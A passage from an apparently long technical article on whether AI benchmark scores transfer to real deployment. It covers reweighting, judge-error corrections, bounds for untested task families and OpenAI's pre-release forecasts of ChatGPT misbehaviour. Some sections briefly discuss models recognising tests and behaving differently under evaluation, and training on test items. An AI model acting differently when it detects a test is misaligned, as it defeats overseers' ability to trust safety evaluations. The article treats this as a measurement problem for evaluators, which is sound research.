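In its full form, S-admissibility already includes the last three assumptions. Holding $Z$ fixed blocks the path from a selection node through the recorded features to the outcome, but not the paths $S \rightarrow D \rightarrow Y$, $S \rightarrow R \rightarrow O \rightarrow Y$ and $S \rightarrow U \rightarrow O \rightarrow Y$, which run respectively through human use, what the model infers about its situation, and its familiarity with the items. These three assumptions have separate entries because each needs different evidence and a different remedy. The S-admissibility entry then covers every other unrecorded feature and the mechanism that turns an output into an outcome.

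*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a shorter list: enough test cases, inputs that represent deployment, and evidence that a pass reflects a real safety property and not "having learned to pass". The second and third requirements overlap substantially with assumptions 2, 3 and 7, but the list doesn't separately address what people do with the output.

### A lead that reverses

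Suppose that 80% of a benchmark's tasks are easy and 20% are hard, while in deployment 30% are easy and 70% are hard. Two models have these success rates, invented for the example:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Benchmark mix | Deployment mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 30% | 78% | 48% |
| Model B | 80% | 45% | 73% | 55.5% |

Model A leads by 5 points on the benchmark, but Model B leads by 7.5 points in deployment, although neither model has changed. A is better at easy tasks and B at hard ones, so A leads whenever more than 60% of the tasks are easy.

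On real leaderboards, changing the weights in the score can change the ranking. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) compares search methods that find suitable skills for AI agents. One method leads when a certain type of query has no weight, and another leads when that type has at least half the weight, even though every prediction stays the same. Other rankings are less sensitive to the weights. In *NFTBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, the top three models keep their places under three different weightings, and the model that moves furthest drops from fourth to sixth.

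Now suppose that Model A's success rate on hard deployment tasks is really 15%. Perhaps its developer trained it on the benchmark's hard items, or perhaps the customer's hard tasks are hard in a way that the label doesn't capture. The deployment-weighted score is still 48%, but the true rate is

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.15 = 0.375 .$$

Neither the benchmark results nor the count of easy and hard tasks reveals the error, and reweighting enlarges it. A mistake of 15 points about hard tasks shifts the average by 3 points under the benchmark's mix, but by 10.5 points under the deployment mix. Finding the mistake requires running Model A on hard tasks from the deployment. With 50 of them, A would solve 7 or 8 on average instead of the 15 predicted from the benchmark, and in most such samples the gap would be too large to attribute to chance.

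Reweighting makes the estimate less precise even when every assumption holds. If the benchmark has 400 easy and 100 hard tasks, Model A's 78% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. The reweighted 48% has a margin of more than 6 points, because it depends mostly on the 100 hard tasks.

### What weights can and cannot repair

Reweighting corrects for a difference between the benchmark and deployment in the mix of recorded features, and such a difference violates none of the seven assumptions. When an assumption fails, reweighting the same results won't help, and the evaluator has to collect other data.

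| Assumption that fails | What to collect |
|---|---|
| Same system | Results for the deployed model and harness |
| S-admissible features | The missing feature in both settings, or outcomes on a sample of target tasks |
| Overlap | Results on the missing kinds of task |
| Score tracks outcome | Scores and real outcomes for the same outputs |
| Same use | Observations of people using outputs in the target |
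| No acting on the test | Behaviour in settings without signs of a test |
| Unlearned items | Results on fresh or private items |

Reweighting by a recorded feature can make a prediction worse if the feature is only a proxy. Suppose a coding benchmark records file length as a measure of difficulty, because hard bugs tend to be in long files, but a customer's files are longer only because its programmers leave more blank lines. Reweighting by length would then predict a lower success rate, although the bugs are no harder. This is the same problem as in the New York language-skill example, where the right course was to carry the average over unchanged.

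Lack of overlap between benchmark and deployment tasks is a serious problem for claims about work in general. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks onto all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. The benchmarks concentrate on programming, while most employment and pay are elsewhere. When a benchmark leaves out some of the work, an analyst can give only a range for the overall success rate. If a tenth of the deployment tasks are of a kind missing from the benchmark, and the reweighted rates of 48% and 55.5% hold for the rest, Model A's overall rate lies between 43.2% and 53.2% and Model B's between about 50% and 60%. These ranges overlap, so it is uncertain which model would perform better.

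Scorers raise a subtler problem. Many evaluations use a language model as a judge of other models' answers, and statisticians correct for its errors with a sample that people have also graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that some corrections fail when the share of right answers changes. Take a judge that passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. On the benchmark, where Model A is right 78% of the time, 94% of the answers that the judge passes are right, and so are 18% of those it rejects. In deployment the judge passes 56% of A's answers. Applying the 94% and 18% there gives an estimate of 61%, when the truth is 48%. The judge's own pass rates give the correct figure:

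$$\frac{0.56 - 0.20}{0.95 - 0.20} = 0.48 .$$

The rates at which the judge passes right and wrong answers carry over if it treats each kind of answer the same way in both settings. The share of passed answers that are right depends on these rates and on how often the model is right, which is what we want to know.

A difference in human use is repairable if someone records it. The calculation resembles the one for cholesterol, with observations from the target in the middle:

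$$E^*[Y \mid do(m,h)] = \sum_{z,o,d} E[Y \mid o,d,z]\; P^*(d \mid o,z)\; P(o \mid do(m,h),z)\; P^*(z).$$

The formula takes the outputs from the benchmark, people's habits from the target, and the result of each combination from any study that recorded all three. It requires that no hidden factor affects both what people do and the outcome. For example, it would give misleading results if the most careful reviewers also got the simplest cases.

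An average catch rate for reviewers is too coarse to predict how each system will perform after review. Reynolds describes a benchmark that predicts how often systems write defective legal drafts, and lawyers who catch 90% of the defects across all the systems' drafts. Even if both studies use the same systems and requests, multiplying a system's defect rate by the 10% that lawyers miss can misstate how many defects remain. In an extreme case with two systems, the low-scoring one invents citations in 36 of 100 drafts, and lawyers catch them all. The high-scoring one omits a controlling case in 4 of 100, and lawyers catch none. The lawyers have caught 36 of 40 defects, or 90%, but the high-scoring system has four defective drafts left after review and the low-scoring one has none.

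Some failures can be corrected once a benchmark records the missing variable. If it lists when each item first appeared, an analyst can treat age as a task feature and give no weight to items older than the model's training data. This addresses memorised items, but not a developer's repeated adjustment of the harness to raise the score. How the model interprets its situation is harder to adjust for because it depends on which model is chosen. If the model interprets every benchmark task as a test, there is also no overlap with deployment tasks that it doesn't interpret as tests. Weighting then cannot remove the effect of being tested, just as it could not remove the effect of taking part in the obesity trial.

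Even the deployment mix, $P^*(z)$, may depend on the system being deployed. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that in open-ended use, what people type next depends on the model's replies, the interface and the workflow. The right weights are then $P^*(z \mid do(m,h))$, the mix that would arise if this system were in place. Logs from an older model may understate the share of hard tasks, since users who see a new assistant fix small bugs may start to bring it larger ones.

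### What levels, rankings and uplift each need

A level, such as "48% of the customer's tasks", needs all seven assumptions and the deployment mix.

A ranking can stay correct despite errors that affect both models equally. If Models A and B each lose 15 points on hard tasks in deployment, their rates fall to 37.5% and 45%, and B still leads by 7.5 points. If only A loses 15 points, B leads by more. If only B does, its rate falls to 45% and A leads with 48%. So a ranking needs the assumptions to hold only for the difference between the models, and only closely enough to preserve their order. Errors from training on test items are unlikely to cancel, because one developer may have done far more of it than another. The same is true of errors from recognising tests, which some models may do more readily than others.

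If A beats B on every recorded kind of task, A's average is higher for any deployment mix of those tasks, because a weighted average of positive differences is positive. Publishing results for each kind of task therefore lets readers who don't know the mix check whether A's lead depends on it, which they can't do from a single overall score.

Measuring uplift requires a comparison group, which ordinary benchmarks lack. Suppose a firm's staff succeed on 85% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones when working without AI, and when given Model A, they submit its answers unchanged.

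| | Staff alone | With Model A | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark mix | 72% | 78% | 6 points |
| Deployment mix | 39.5% | 48% | 8.5 points |

Model A scores 30 points lower in deployment, but its uplift is larger because it helps most with hard tasks. A low score on realistic tasks therefore does not prove that a model makes little difference.

To carry an uplift over, the analyst needs overlap in people as well as tasks, with every combination present both with and without AI. The recorded features must cover everything that changes the difference between the two groups, which may be fewer things than affect success itself. Which features these are depends on whether the analyst measures the difference in points or as a ratio, as in the Russian roulette example. Test awareness and learned items distort only the group with AI, so their effects don't cancel. How people use the output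 matters more for uplift than for any other quantity. Staff who correct A's mistakes on easy tasks would gain more than the table shows, and staff who trust A where they know better would gain less.

*Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) simulates such a case. The treatment is using AI to find software defects, and the target is a population of 1,000 whose years of experience affect the result. The simulation compares two transportability methods with a plain difference in means and a regression. For real trials, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to state what further evidence would be needed to extend a finding to other people, tasks, organisations or AI systems.

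### Current methods for deployment-weighted scores

Analysts already reweight scores in simple ways. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports results from before and after the makers of a puzzle set corrected some faults in it. To make the results comparable, it recomputes the old average, weighting the accuracy on each task family by that family's number of tasks in the corrected set. The paper describes the comparison as approximate because nobody reran the old models on the corrected tasks. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), some questions dropped out when the researchers rewrote them in other writing styles, and hard questions may have dropped out more often. To correct for this, the researchers group questions by difficulty and restore the original proportions. They measure difficulty by the average success of all the models, so that a question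 doesn't count as hard merely because one model struggles with it.

More elaborate methods aim to reduce the cost of expert grading. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a benchmark where experts have graded only some of the answers, but an automatic judge has scored them all. Within each level of difficulty, the method compares the judge's average score on the expert-graded answers with its average on all the answers. If the average is higher on the graded answers, the method adjusts the success rate down. The adjustment averages out to zero, so a biased judge does not bias the result. In tests on eight benchmarks, the method's success rates by features such as difficulty, school grade or question length had a mean squared error about 5.5 times smaller than rates from the expert grades alone.

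Zhang and colleagues extend the method to deployment by weighting each answer by $P^*(z)/P(z)$. In the example above, an easy task counts 0.375 times and a hard one 3.5 times. They prove that the estimate approaches the true deployment rate if success at each $z$ is the same in both settings and the weights are known and bounded, but none of their experiments involves a deployment mix. They also estimate the gap between two models directly, which is often more precise than subtracting two separate estimates because both models answer the same questions. That would help with Models A and B, because on a benchmark of 500 tasks, B's reweighted lead of 7.5 points would be only about 1.6 standard errors if the two models' results were independent.

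The analyst usually has to estimate the weights, which is hard when $z$ describes text. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) studies human ratings of chatbot answers when both the raters and the conversations differ from those in deployment. Its method combines weights with predictions from a statistical model, aided by a language model that plays a rater with given characteristics. The statistical model predicts the ratings in the target, and the method corrects the resulting estimate using the weighted errors of the model's predictions in the source. The corrected estimate is reliable if either the weights or the predictions are good enough.

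In one test by Guerdan and colleagues, the source conversations were on controversial topics, the target conversations were unguided, and GPT-5's ratings stood in for people's. On a scale from 1 to 100, the plain average of the source ratings was off by 1.3 points, reweighting alone by 25.5, and the combined method by about 0.5. This is strong evidence against using naive weights on text, though the data were partly simulated. The combined method also assumes "no concept drift", which is S-admissibility again: the same kind of rater gives the same kind of answer the same ratings in both settings. If that assumption fails, the method's two chances to get the estimate right do not protect it.

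*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* avoids weights by predicting results for each prompt. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, used up to 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two models and choose the better one. They trained a language model to read a prompt $z$ and give each of 130 models a strength $\theta(z)$. The predicted chance that B beats A on that prompt is

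$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_B(z) - \theta_A(z))}} .$$

A firm can average these chances over its own prompts to rank the models without running any of them on those prompts. Only 0.6% of the site's prompts are about SQL, a database language, so the site would need about a million votes in total to produce a separate SQL ranking. In tests on Chinese and mathematics prompts, the predicted ranking settled close to the real one after 100 to 250 prompts.

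The method measures performance by the preferences of the site's visitors and assumes that the firm's staff would vote the same way. Frick and colleagues offer some evidence that the predictions are useful beyond visitors' preferences. On LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with checkable answers, choosing the predicted best model for each question scored higher than always using any single model in the pool. This result supports using the method to choose between models, but it does not measure how often the chosen model will be right on a firm's own work.

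*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) predicts a model's score on a new coding benchmark from its results on an old one, without running any code. It fits a probability model to the prompts of each benchmark and weights the old results by the ratio of the two probabilities. The method assumes that, for a fixed model and metric, the distribution of prompts entirely determines expected performance. This is reasonable if the prompt contains everything relevant about a task, but identical prompts can lead to different scores if one benchmark's hidden tests are stricter than the other's. The method must also assume that a model does about equally well on similar prompts, because two benchmarks rarely share a prompt.

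All these methods require deciding what the weights should represent. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across covers 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average length of the span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Similarly, a benchmark that counts each topic once can understate the errors users meet if the model's weak topics are also the broad ones. Some benchmarks weight tasks by value instead of frequency. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, cites one that weights each task by the human labour time it takes or a proxy for its price, and recommends that benchmark makers state where such weights come from. A safety regulator might prefer to weight tasks by the harm a failure would cause.

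The success rates may also differ between the benchmark and deployment, whatever weights are applied to them. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) finds that models tend to do worse after deployment when users' prompts differ more from the models' training prompts. This correlation does not show how much of the loss comes from a change in the mix of tasks and how much from lower success on tasks with the same recorded features. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which studies language models that answer consumer surveys in place of people, argues that analysts should identify the kind of difference before correcting for it, because reweighting corrects only for a change in the mix.

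*CS-WCP* (2026) uses that distinction in its experiments on automatic judges. In half of its 672 transfers, the target mixes the same three kinds of material in new proportions, so overlap is certain and no weight exceeds three. In the other half, the target is a different task and the assumption may be false. The researchers also test whether a sample of graded answers from the target can detect a failure.

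Such a sample is useful even when it is small. Reynolds notes that a firm that tests its own cases may not need the benchmark, since it has direct evidence about its workflow. But with 50 graded tasks, a success rate of 48% has a margin of error of about ±14 points, compared with ±6 for the reweighted benchmark score. The firm can use the 50 tasks to check for a large error in the assumptions and, if it finds none, rely on the benchmark for a more precise estimate.

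## Predicting performance on task families left out of the benchmark

Reweighting can correct the mix of tasks only when the benchmark contains every kind of task that occurs in deployment. Suppose a company already uses Model A, which succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and now also wants it to reconcile accounts in spreadsheets. The benchmark has no such tasks, and they make up 20% of the new workload. The old work keeps its proportions, so its easy tasks are now 24% of the total and its hard tasks 56%. If $q$ is A's success rate on the spreadsheets, its overall rate is

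$$0.24 \times 0.9 + 0.56 \times 0.3 + 0.2\,q = 0.384 + 0.2\,q .$$

Without further assumptions, $q$ could be anything from 0 to 1, so Model A's overall rate could be anywhere from 38.4% to 58.4%, and Model B's from 44.4% to 64.4%. B leads by 7.5 points on the tasks the benchmark covers, so A would have to beat B by more than 30 points on the spreadsheets to have the higher overall rate.

The simplest remedy is to test A on some spreadsheets. Even 30 would usually be enough to estimate $q$ to within 18 points and the overall rate to within 4. But sometimes nobody can run the new tasks, because they are dangerous, too expensive to score, or don't exist yet. The analyst can then either predict $q$ from features that the old and new tasks share, or accept a range and look for defensible ways to narrow it.

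### Describing new tasks by the features of old ones

To predict $q$, the analyst describes every task by the same features $z$ and assumes that success depends on nothing else about the family $f$ that a task belongs to:

$$E[Y \mid do(m,h), z, f] = E[Y \mid do(m,h), z] \quad \text{for every family } f.$$

The benchmark then needs tasks with the same features as the new ones, but these can come from other families. If 40% of the spreadsheet tasks have the features of easy tasks and 60% have those of hard ones, the prediction is $q = 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.54$, and the overall rate is 49.2%. The analyst gets a single number instead of a range only by assuming that the features capture everything the spreadsheet tasks require.

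The labels "easy" and "hard" are too crude for this purpose. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales that rate what a question demands of whoever answers it. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, and the other two rate how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above". A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate number measures how hard the answer is to guess, since multiple-choice questions are easier to get right by luck.

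GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on the scales. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with levels that five people agreed on for a sample of the questions. Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on all the questions. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time, using only questions that don't have a higher level on any other scale.

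Unlike a raw score, a measure of ability based on a model's success at each level of difficulty carries over to a new mix of questions. For example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and answers 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If someone repeated the hardest of those questions 500 times, its score would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level of difficulty would be the same.

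Zhou and colleagues also tested how well the ratings predict individual answers. For each language model, they trained a predictor that uses a question's 19 ratings to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. They compared it with two predictors that use the question's text, one based on word embeddings (lists of numbers representing the meanings of words) and the other a small Llama model trained for the purpose. The figures below are AUROC values, which give the chance that a predictor assigns a higher probability to a random question the language model gets right than to a random one it gets wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The averages give more weight to the stronger language models.

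| Predictor | Questions from familiar tasks | Tasks left out of training | Benchmarks left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

All three do about equally well on familiar tasks, so a test with only familiar tasks would not have shown which features carry over. On unfamiliar benchmarks the word embeddings are useless, and for GPT-4o they do worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.40. The demand ratings lose some accuracy but remain informative. Their probabilities also stay fairly realistic, with an average calibration error of about 4 percentage points on the left-out benchmarks, against 11 for the embeddings and 12 for the Llama model. However, each language model has only one calibration figure for all the left-out benchmarks combined, which doesn't show how large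 the error is on the worst of them. A company with one new kind of work would find that worst-case error more useful.

Predictions lose more accuracy on left-out benchmarks for some models than for others. The AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the research, cites an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure is close to the AUROC for those two models on familiar tasks, and they are among the models for which the method works best.

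Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to gaps in the data. Many of the 20 benchmarks have combinations of demands that the others lack, so overlap fails here too, and few questions are hard enough for the best models to get wrong. The researchers expect predictions for new benchmarks to become as good as those for familiar tasks once the training questions cover the whole range of demands.

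That explanation is plausible, but a demand missing from the scales would cause the same loss. One could tell the two apart by testing predictions only on left-out questions whose ratings closely match those of training questions. If poor coverage is the whole problem, these predictions should be as accurate as those for familiar tasks. Some demands are certainly missing, since the scales do not fully cover navigation and leave out images and robotics. Few of the questions involve the kind of interaction that agents face. The spreadsheet work may fall into one of those gaps.

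### Tests from one benchmark to another

Other researchers have tested narrower predictions. *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, which predicts coding scores from prompts alone, had an average error of 1.1 percentage points for code correctness across four CodeLlama models and nine benchmarks, with a worst error of 1.9 points. For the share of problems solved at the first attempt, the average error was 2.15 points.

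These errors are small, but the method explicitly assumes overlap between the old and new prompts. When few old prompts resemble the new ones, those few get enormous weights, which the method caps to keep the estimate stable. The cap also pulls the estimate towards the old benchmark's average, so the estimate can look stable when the least data supports it. The nine benchmarks all consist of coding prompts, so such failures are less likely here than in a move from coding to accounting.

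*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) estimated 35 abilities in mathematics, such as algebra and multi-step problem solving, for 41 models. A language model marked which abilities each question requires, and experts checked its work. The study then estimated the abilities using *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that separates the test-taker's ability from the question's difficulty. For unseen questions, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks. This drop is smaller than the one Zhou and colleagues found, but the benchmarks also differed less, since two of the three are versions of the same collection of exam questions. Estimates were unreliable for abilities with fewer than ten questions, which is a problem for anyone whose new tasks depend on an ability the benchmark rarely tests.

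Names of abilities can also suggest connections that the scores don't support. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) examined whether scores on four well-known tests of common sense predict performance on eight tasks that require it, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what a character wrongly believes. They used 23 models from six series, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2. They fitted their prediction to five series, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for each series. To isolate the contribution of common sense, they checked whether the common-sense scores improved on predictions based on model size and tests of grammar, science and mathematics.

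The improvement was consistent for only a few tasks, most clearly those about false beliefs and whether a story is physically possible. Performance on tasks about emotions and sarcasm remained hard to predict. Social benchmarks were not reliably better at predicting performance on social tasks, nor physical benchmarks on physical tasks. Yet scores on the four original benchmarks were highly correlated across models, at about 0.92 on average. Agreement among benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that they predict performance on other tasks.

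Some of the failures may be noise. The emotion task has only 31 items, so the score of a model that succeeds half the time has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Gevers and Daelemans also included versions of the benchmarks with faulty items removed or questions reworded, and these predicted the eight tasks no better than the originals.

Agents are a harder test because they must carry out many steps with tools. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, an IBM-led paper, discusses a competition in which 149 teams built agents for maintaining industrial equipment. The organisers ranked entries on public scenarios and then on hidden ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 for the 20 teams ranked on planning the work and −0.13 for the 13 teams ranked on carrying it out.

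*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), a separate account of the same competition, reports a correlation of 0.62 for planning and the same −0.13 for execution. Its p-value of 0.04 for planning is consistent with about 11 teams, so the two papers may have counted different entries. It concludes that public execution scores are "essentially uninformative" about hidden ones. That conclusion is too strong for 13 teams, because the 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to +0.45 and so includes moderate positive correlations. The teams had also tuned their agents on the public scenarios, so this tuning, rather than differences between the scenarios, may explain part of the change in rankings.

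*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes a test that comes closer to the spreadsheet problem. The competition's benchmark has six parts, including chillers, compressors and hydraulic pumps. An evaluator would rank agents on five parts, check the ranking on the sixth, and repeat this until each part has been left out once. The paper suggests such a ranking is dependable if the correlation reaches 0.85, but nobody has run the test yet.

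### Whether one general ability is enough

These mixed results might matter little if most differences between models are due to a single general ability. A model that writes better code than another usually also answers science questions better, so its overall standing might be enough to predict its performance on spreadsheet tasks.

Several findings support this. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, give each model one ability $\theta$. The probability that the model answers question $j$ correctly is then

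$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d_j(\theta - z_j)}},$$

where $z_j$ is the question's difficulty and $d_j$ describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The method needs only 50 questions per benchmark to estimate how a new model's performance grows with training, after a calibration on answers from earlier models. An ability estimated on one benchmark also predicts scores on others, as long as they are meant to measure the same thing.

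This saves a lot of testing when a new model is given questions that other models have already answered. Truong and colleagues can predict how the new model will do because those answers reveal $z_j$ and $d_j$. The company, however, wants to know how a familiar model will do on a new task family. If no model has tried the spreadsheets, nobody knows how difficult they are, and $\theta$ alone doesn't give a success rate.

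The number of general abilities also depends on which models researchers include. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in the supplement to the *Nature* version of their study, contrast two analyses of benchmark scores. One produced three underlying factors, interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while the other produced a single general factor. Both are based on correlations across a population of models, so the number of factors can change as models are added.

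The clearest evidence of what a general factor leaves out comes from *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, 2026), which tested 45 models on 13 document-image tasks in five languages, such as transcribing text, summarising a page and answering questions about tables. The average correlation between tasks was 0.66, but it fell to 0.09 after removing the effect of each model's overall quality. Once a model's overall quality is known, its result on one task adds almost nothing to predictions of its results on most others. Closely related tasks did remain correlated, and models that were unusually good at transcription tended to be worse at extracting meaning.

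The following equation separates the parts of a score:

$$\text{score}_{mf} = a_m + b_f + e_{mf} .$$

Here $a_m$ is the general ability of model $m$, $b_f$ is how easy family $f$ is for models on average, and $e_{mf}$ is how far the model's score on that family departs from what the other two terms predict. A correlation across models doesn't depend on $b_f$. If every model scored exactly 40 points lower on spreadsheets than on code, the correlation would be perfect, but a company that expected a model to match its coding score on spreadsheets would overestimate its performance by 40 points.

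Suppose models' scores on each family have a standard deviation of 12 points, and general ability accounts for the whole correlation of 0.66. The departures from the scores that general ability predicts then have a standard deviation of $12 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.66}$, or about 7 points. Even someone who knew a model's general ability and the family's difficulty exactly would often be wrong about the model's score by that much.

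This may be good enough for choosing between Models A and B. If they have the same general ability and independent departures, the gap between them on spreadsheets has a standard deviation of about 10 points. A would need to lead by more than 30 points on spreadsheets to score higher overall, so B's lead is fairly safe. The general factor therefore helps predict rankings, unless one developer has trained its model specifically for the new work. It helps much less in predicting the level of performance, which depends on $b_f$.

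People can try to guess $b_f$ from a description of the task. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, collected 2,290 descriptions of tests from research papers, each with a score for GPT-4 or GPT-4o. They removed the dataset names and asked other models to predict the scores. GPT-5 was off by about 15 points on average, while always guessing the average score gave an error of 21 to 23. GPT-5 did equally well on 2025 papers published after its training data ended, so it was probably not just recalling published results. In a small trial, seven doctoral students had an average error of nearly 20 points.

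GPT-5 was better at judging which of two parts of the same benchmark would be harder, especially when the real gap was large. Its average error on exact scores is still considerable, but it matters less when the new family is a small part of the work. An error of 15 points on the spreadsheets changes A's predicted overall rate by 3 points, but would change it by all 15 if the company used A only for spreadsheets.

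### Bounds instead of predictions

An analyst who doesn't trust any of these predictions can report a range. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2024) extends transportability to cases where the available data do not determine the answer. Its approach, *partial transportability*, finds the lowest and highest answers among all the causal models that fit both the selection diagram and the data.

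In the earlier coin-toss example, everyone in the target's ordinary records recovers, and half of them chose the treatment. If everyone had to take it, the half who already do would still recover, but the others might or might not, so the recovery rate would be between 50% and 100%. The two models in that example give exactly 50% and 100%, so no analysis of the same data could narrow the range.

A selection diagram alone does not narrow the range for the spreadsheets. It may show that A's success depends on the features of the task, but not how A performs on features that nobody has tested. Knowing the direction of an effect would help. If the company is confident that spreadsheets are at least as hard for A as the benchmark's hard tasks, then $q$ is at most 30%, and the overall rate is between 38.4% and 44.4%. This assumption narrows the range for the overall rate from 20 points to 6, and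 it is specific enough for an accountant or programmer to dispute.

Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, go further and produce intervals without any data from the target. One of their examples is a respiratory therapy tested in city hospitals, which doctors want to use in a rural region where nobody has collected data. Their method requires four assumptions:

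- The source and the target have the same variables and the same causal graph.
- The same interventions are possible in both.
- The analyst knows which mechanisms may differ.
- The analyst can set a limit on how far those mechanisms may shift.

The method then chooses a single mapping that turns the source's experimental results into predictions for the target. It picks the mapping with the smallest worst-case error across targets within the limit, and uses the remaining error to calculate an interval. Felekis and colleagues call this interval *certified* because, if the assumptions hold, it contains the true answer for every target within the limit.

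In tests on simulated data and a real ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true answer when the limit was as large as the actual shift, but some were too wide to be useful. Stating the direction and size of the expected shift in advance made the intervals several times narrower in cases where both kinds were informative.

A simplified version for Model A shows how much the result depends on the assumed limit. If the analyst assumes that A's success rate on spreadsheets is within 20 points of its 30% rate on hard tasks, then $q$ is between 10% and 50%, and the overall rate is between 40.4% and 48.4%. If A fails on every spreadsheet, the true rate is 38.4%, which is outside the interval because the assumed limit was too small. The benchmark results could not have shown that it was.

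The requirement of shared variables and a shared graph may be hard to meet. Performance on a coding benchmark may never depend on whether a model can track dependencies between cells in a large grid. If that ability determines whether A can reconcile accounts, a graph drawn for code will lack the variable. The analyst can add it, but the coding results contain no information about its effect. The algorithm of Felekis and colleagues also assumes linear equations with added noise, and an AI agent's success or failure doesn't obviously fit that form. For now, their work is more useful for identifying the assumptions an analyst would have to justify than for analyzing benchmarks.

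### How large a shift to allow for

Evidence from earlier shifts could help set the limit. Psychology has a lot of this evidence, because in some projects many laboratories repeated the same experiments with different participants. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analyses two such projects, which together include 680 studies at 65 sites on 25 hypotheses, covering topics such as moral judgement and how people respond to gains and losses.

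They took the sites in pairs and treated one as the source and the other as the target. From the target they used only the participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, education, income and political views. They predicted an interval for the target's result, then checked it against the result the laboratory had obtained.

Intervals that assumed no difference between sites missed the result too often, and so did intervals based on reweighting by participants' characteristics. Laboratories following the same instructions got different results from people with the same recorded characteristics. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes by Lu and colleagues, in which differences in recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites. This is a reason for caution with benchmarks, because evaluators usually know less about what affects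 success than psychologists know about their participants.

However, Jin and colleagues also found that, on a standardised scale, the unexplained difference between two sites was often smaller than the recorded difference in participants' characteristics. The recorded difference can therefore suggest how much to allow for the unexplained one. Intervals built this way contained the target's result as often as they should, and they were much shorter than intervals that allowed for the worst case.

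Jin and colleagues think this works because researchers at the different sites were trying to do the same thing, and the sites differed in many small, unrelated ways. They don't expect it to hold when the differences are deliberate, as when one study recruits students and the next only middle-aged people. By the same reasoning, their rule might apply when a second team collects Python bugs by the same procedure as the first. It is less likely to apply when the tasks change from bugs to spreadsheets, because that is more like a deliberate change in recruitment.

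An evaluator can also set the limit using a benchmark with many families, by leaving out each family in turn, predicting its success rate from the others, and recording the error. If the new family is like another random draw from the same population, the chance that its error will be larger than all the recorded errors is about 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of families. With the six parts of the industrial benchmark, that chance is one in seven, which is high for a safety decision. With 20 families, the number of benchmarks in the study by Zhou and colleagues, it falls to about 5%. But companies do not choose new uses for a model at random from the families that benchmark makers have covered. They may turn to spreadsheets because the work is valuable and nobody has automated it yet, in which case the recorded errors could underestimate the error on the new family.

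## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour in ChatGPT before release

A company that gives a model a new kind of work may have no examples of that work to test it on, but when OpenAI replaces one ChatGPT model with the next, it has records of what people asked the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used these records to forecast how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT, and then measured how often they did.

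Developers usually test for misbehaviour with prompts that are likely to cause it. One such set, OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, comes from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the harassment prompts. In ordinary ChatGPT use the rate was 63 per 100,000 replies, more than 300 times lower. The 21% isn't intended as a forecast of that rate, but developers do use such scores to judge whether a new model will behave better or worse than the last.

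### Replaying old conversations with a new model

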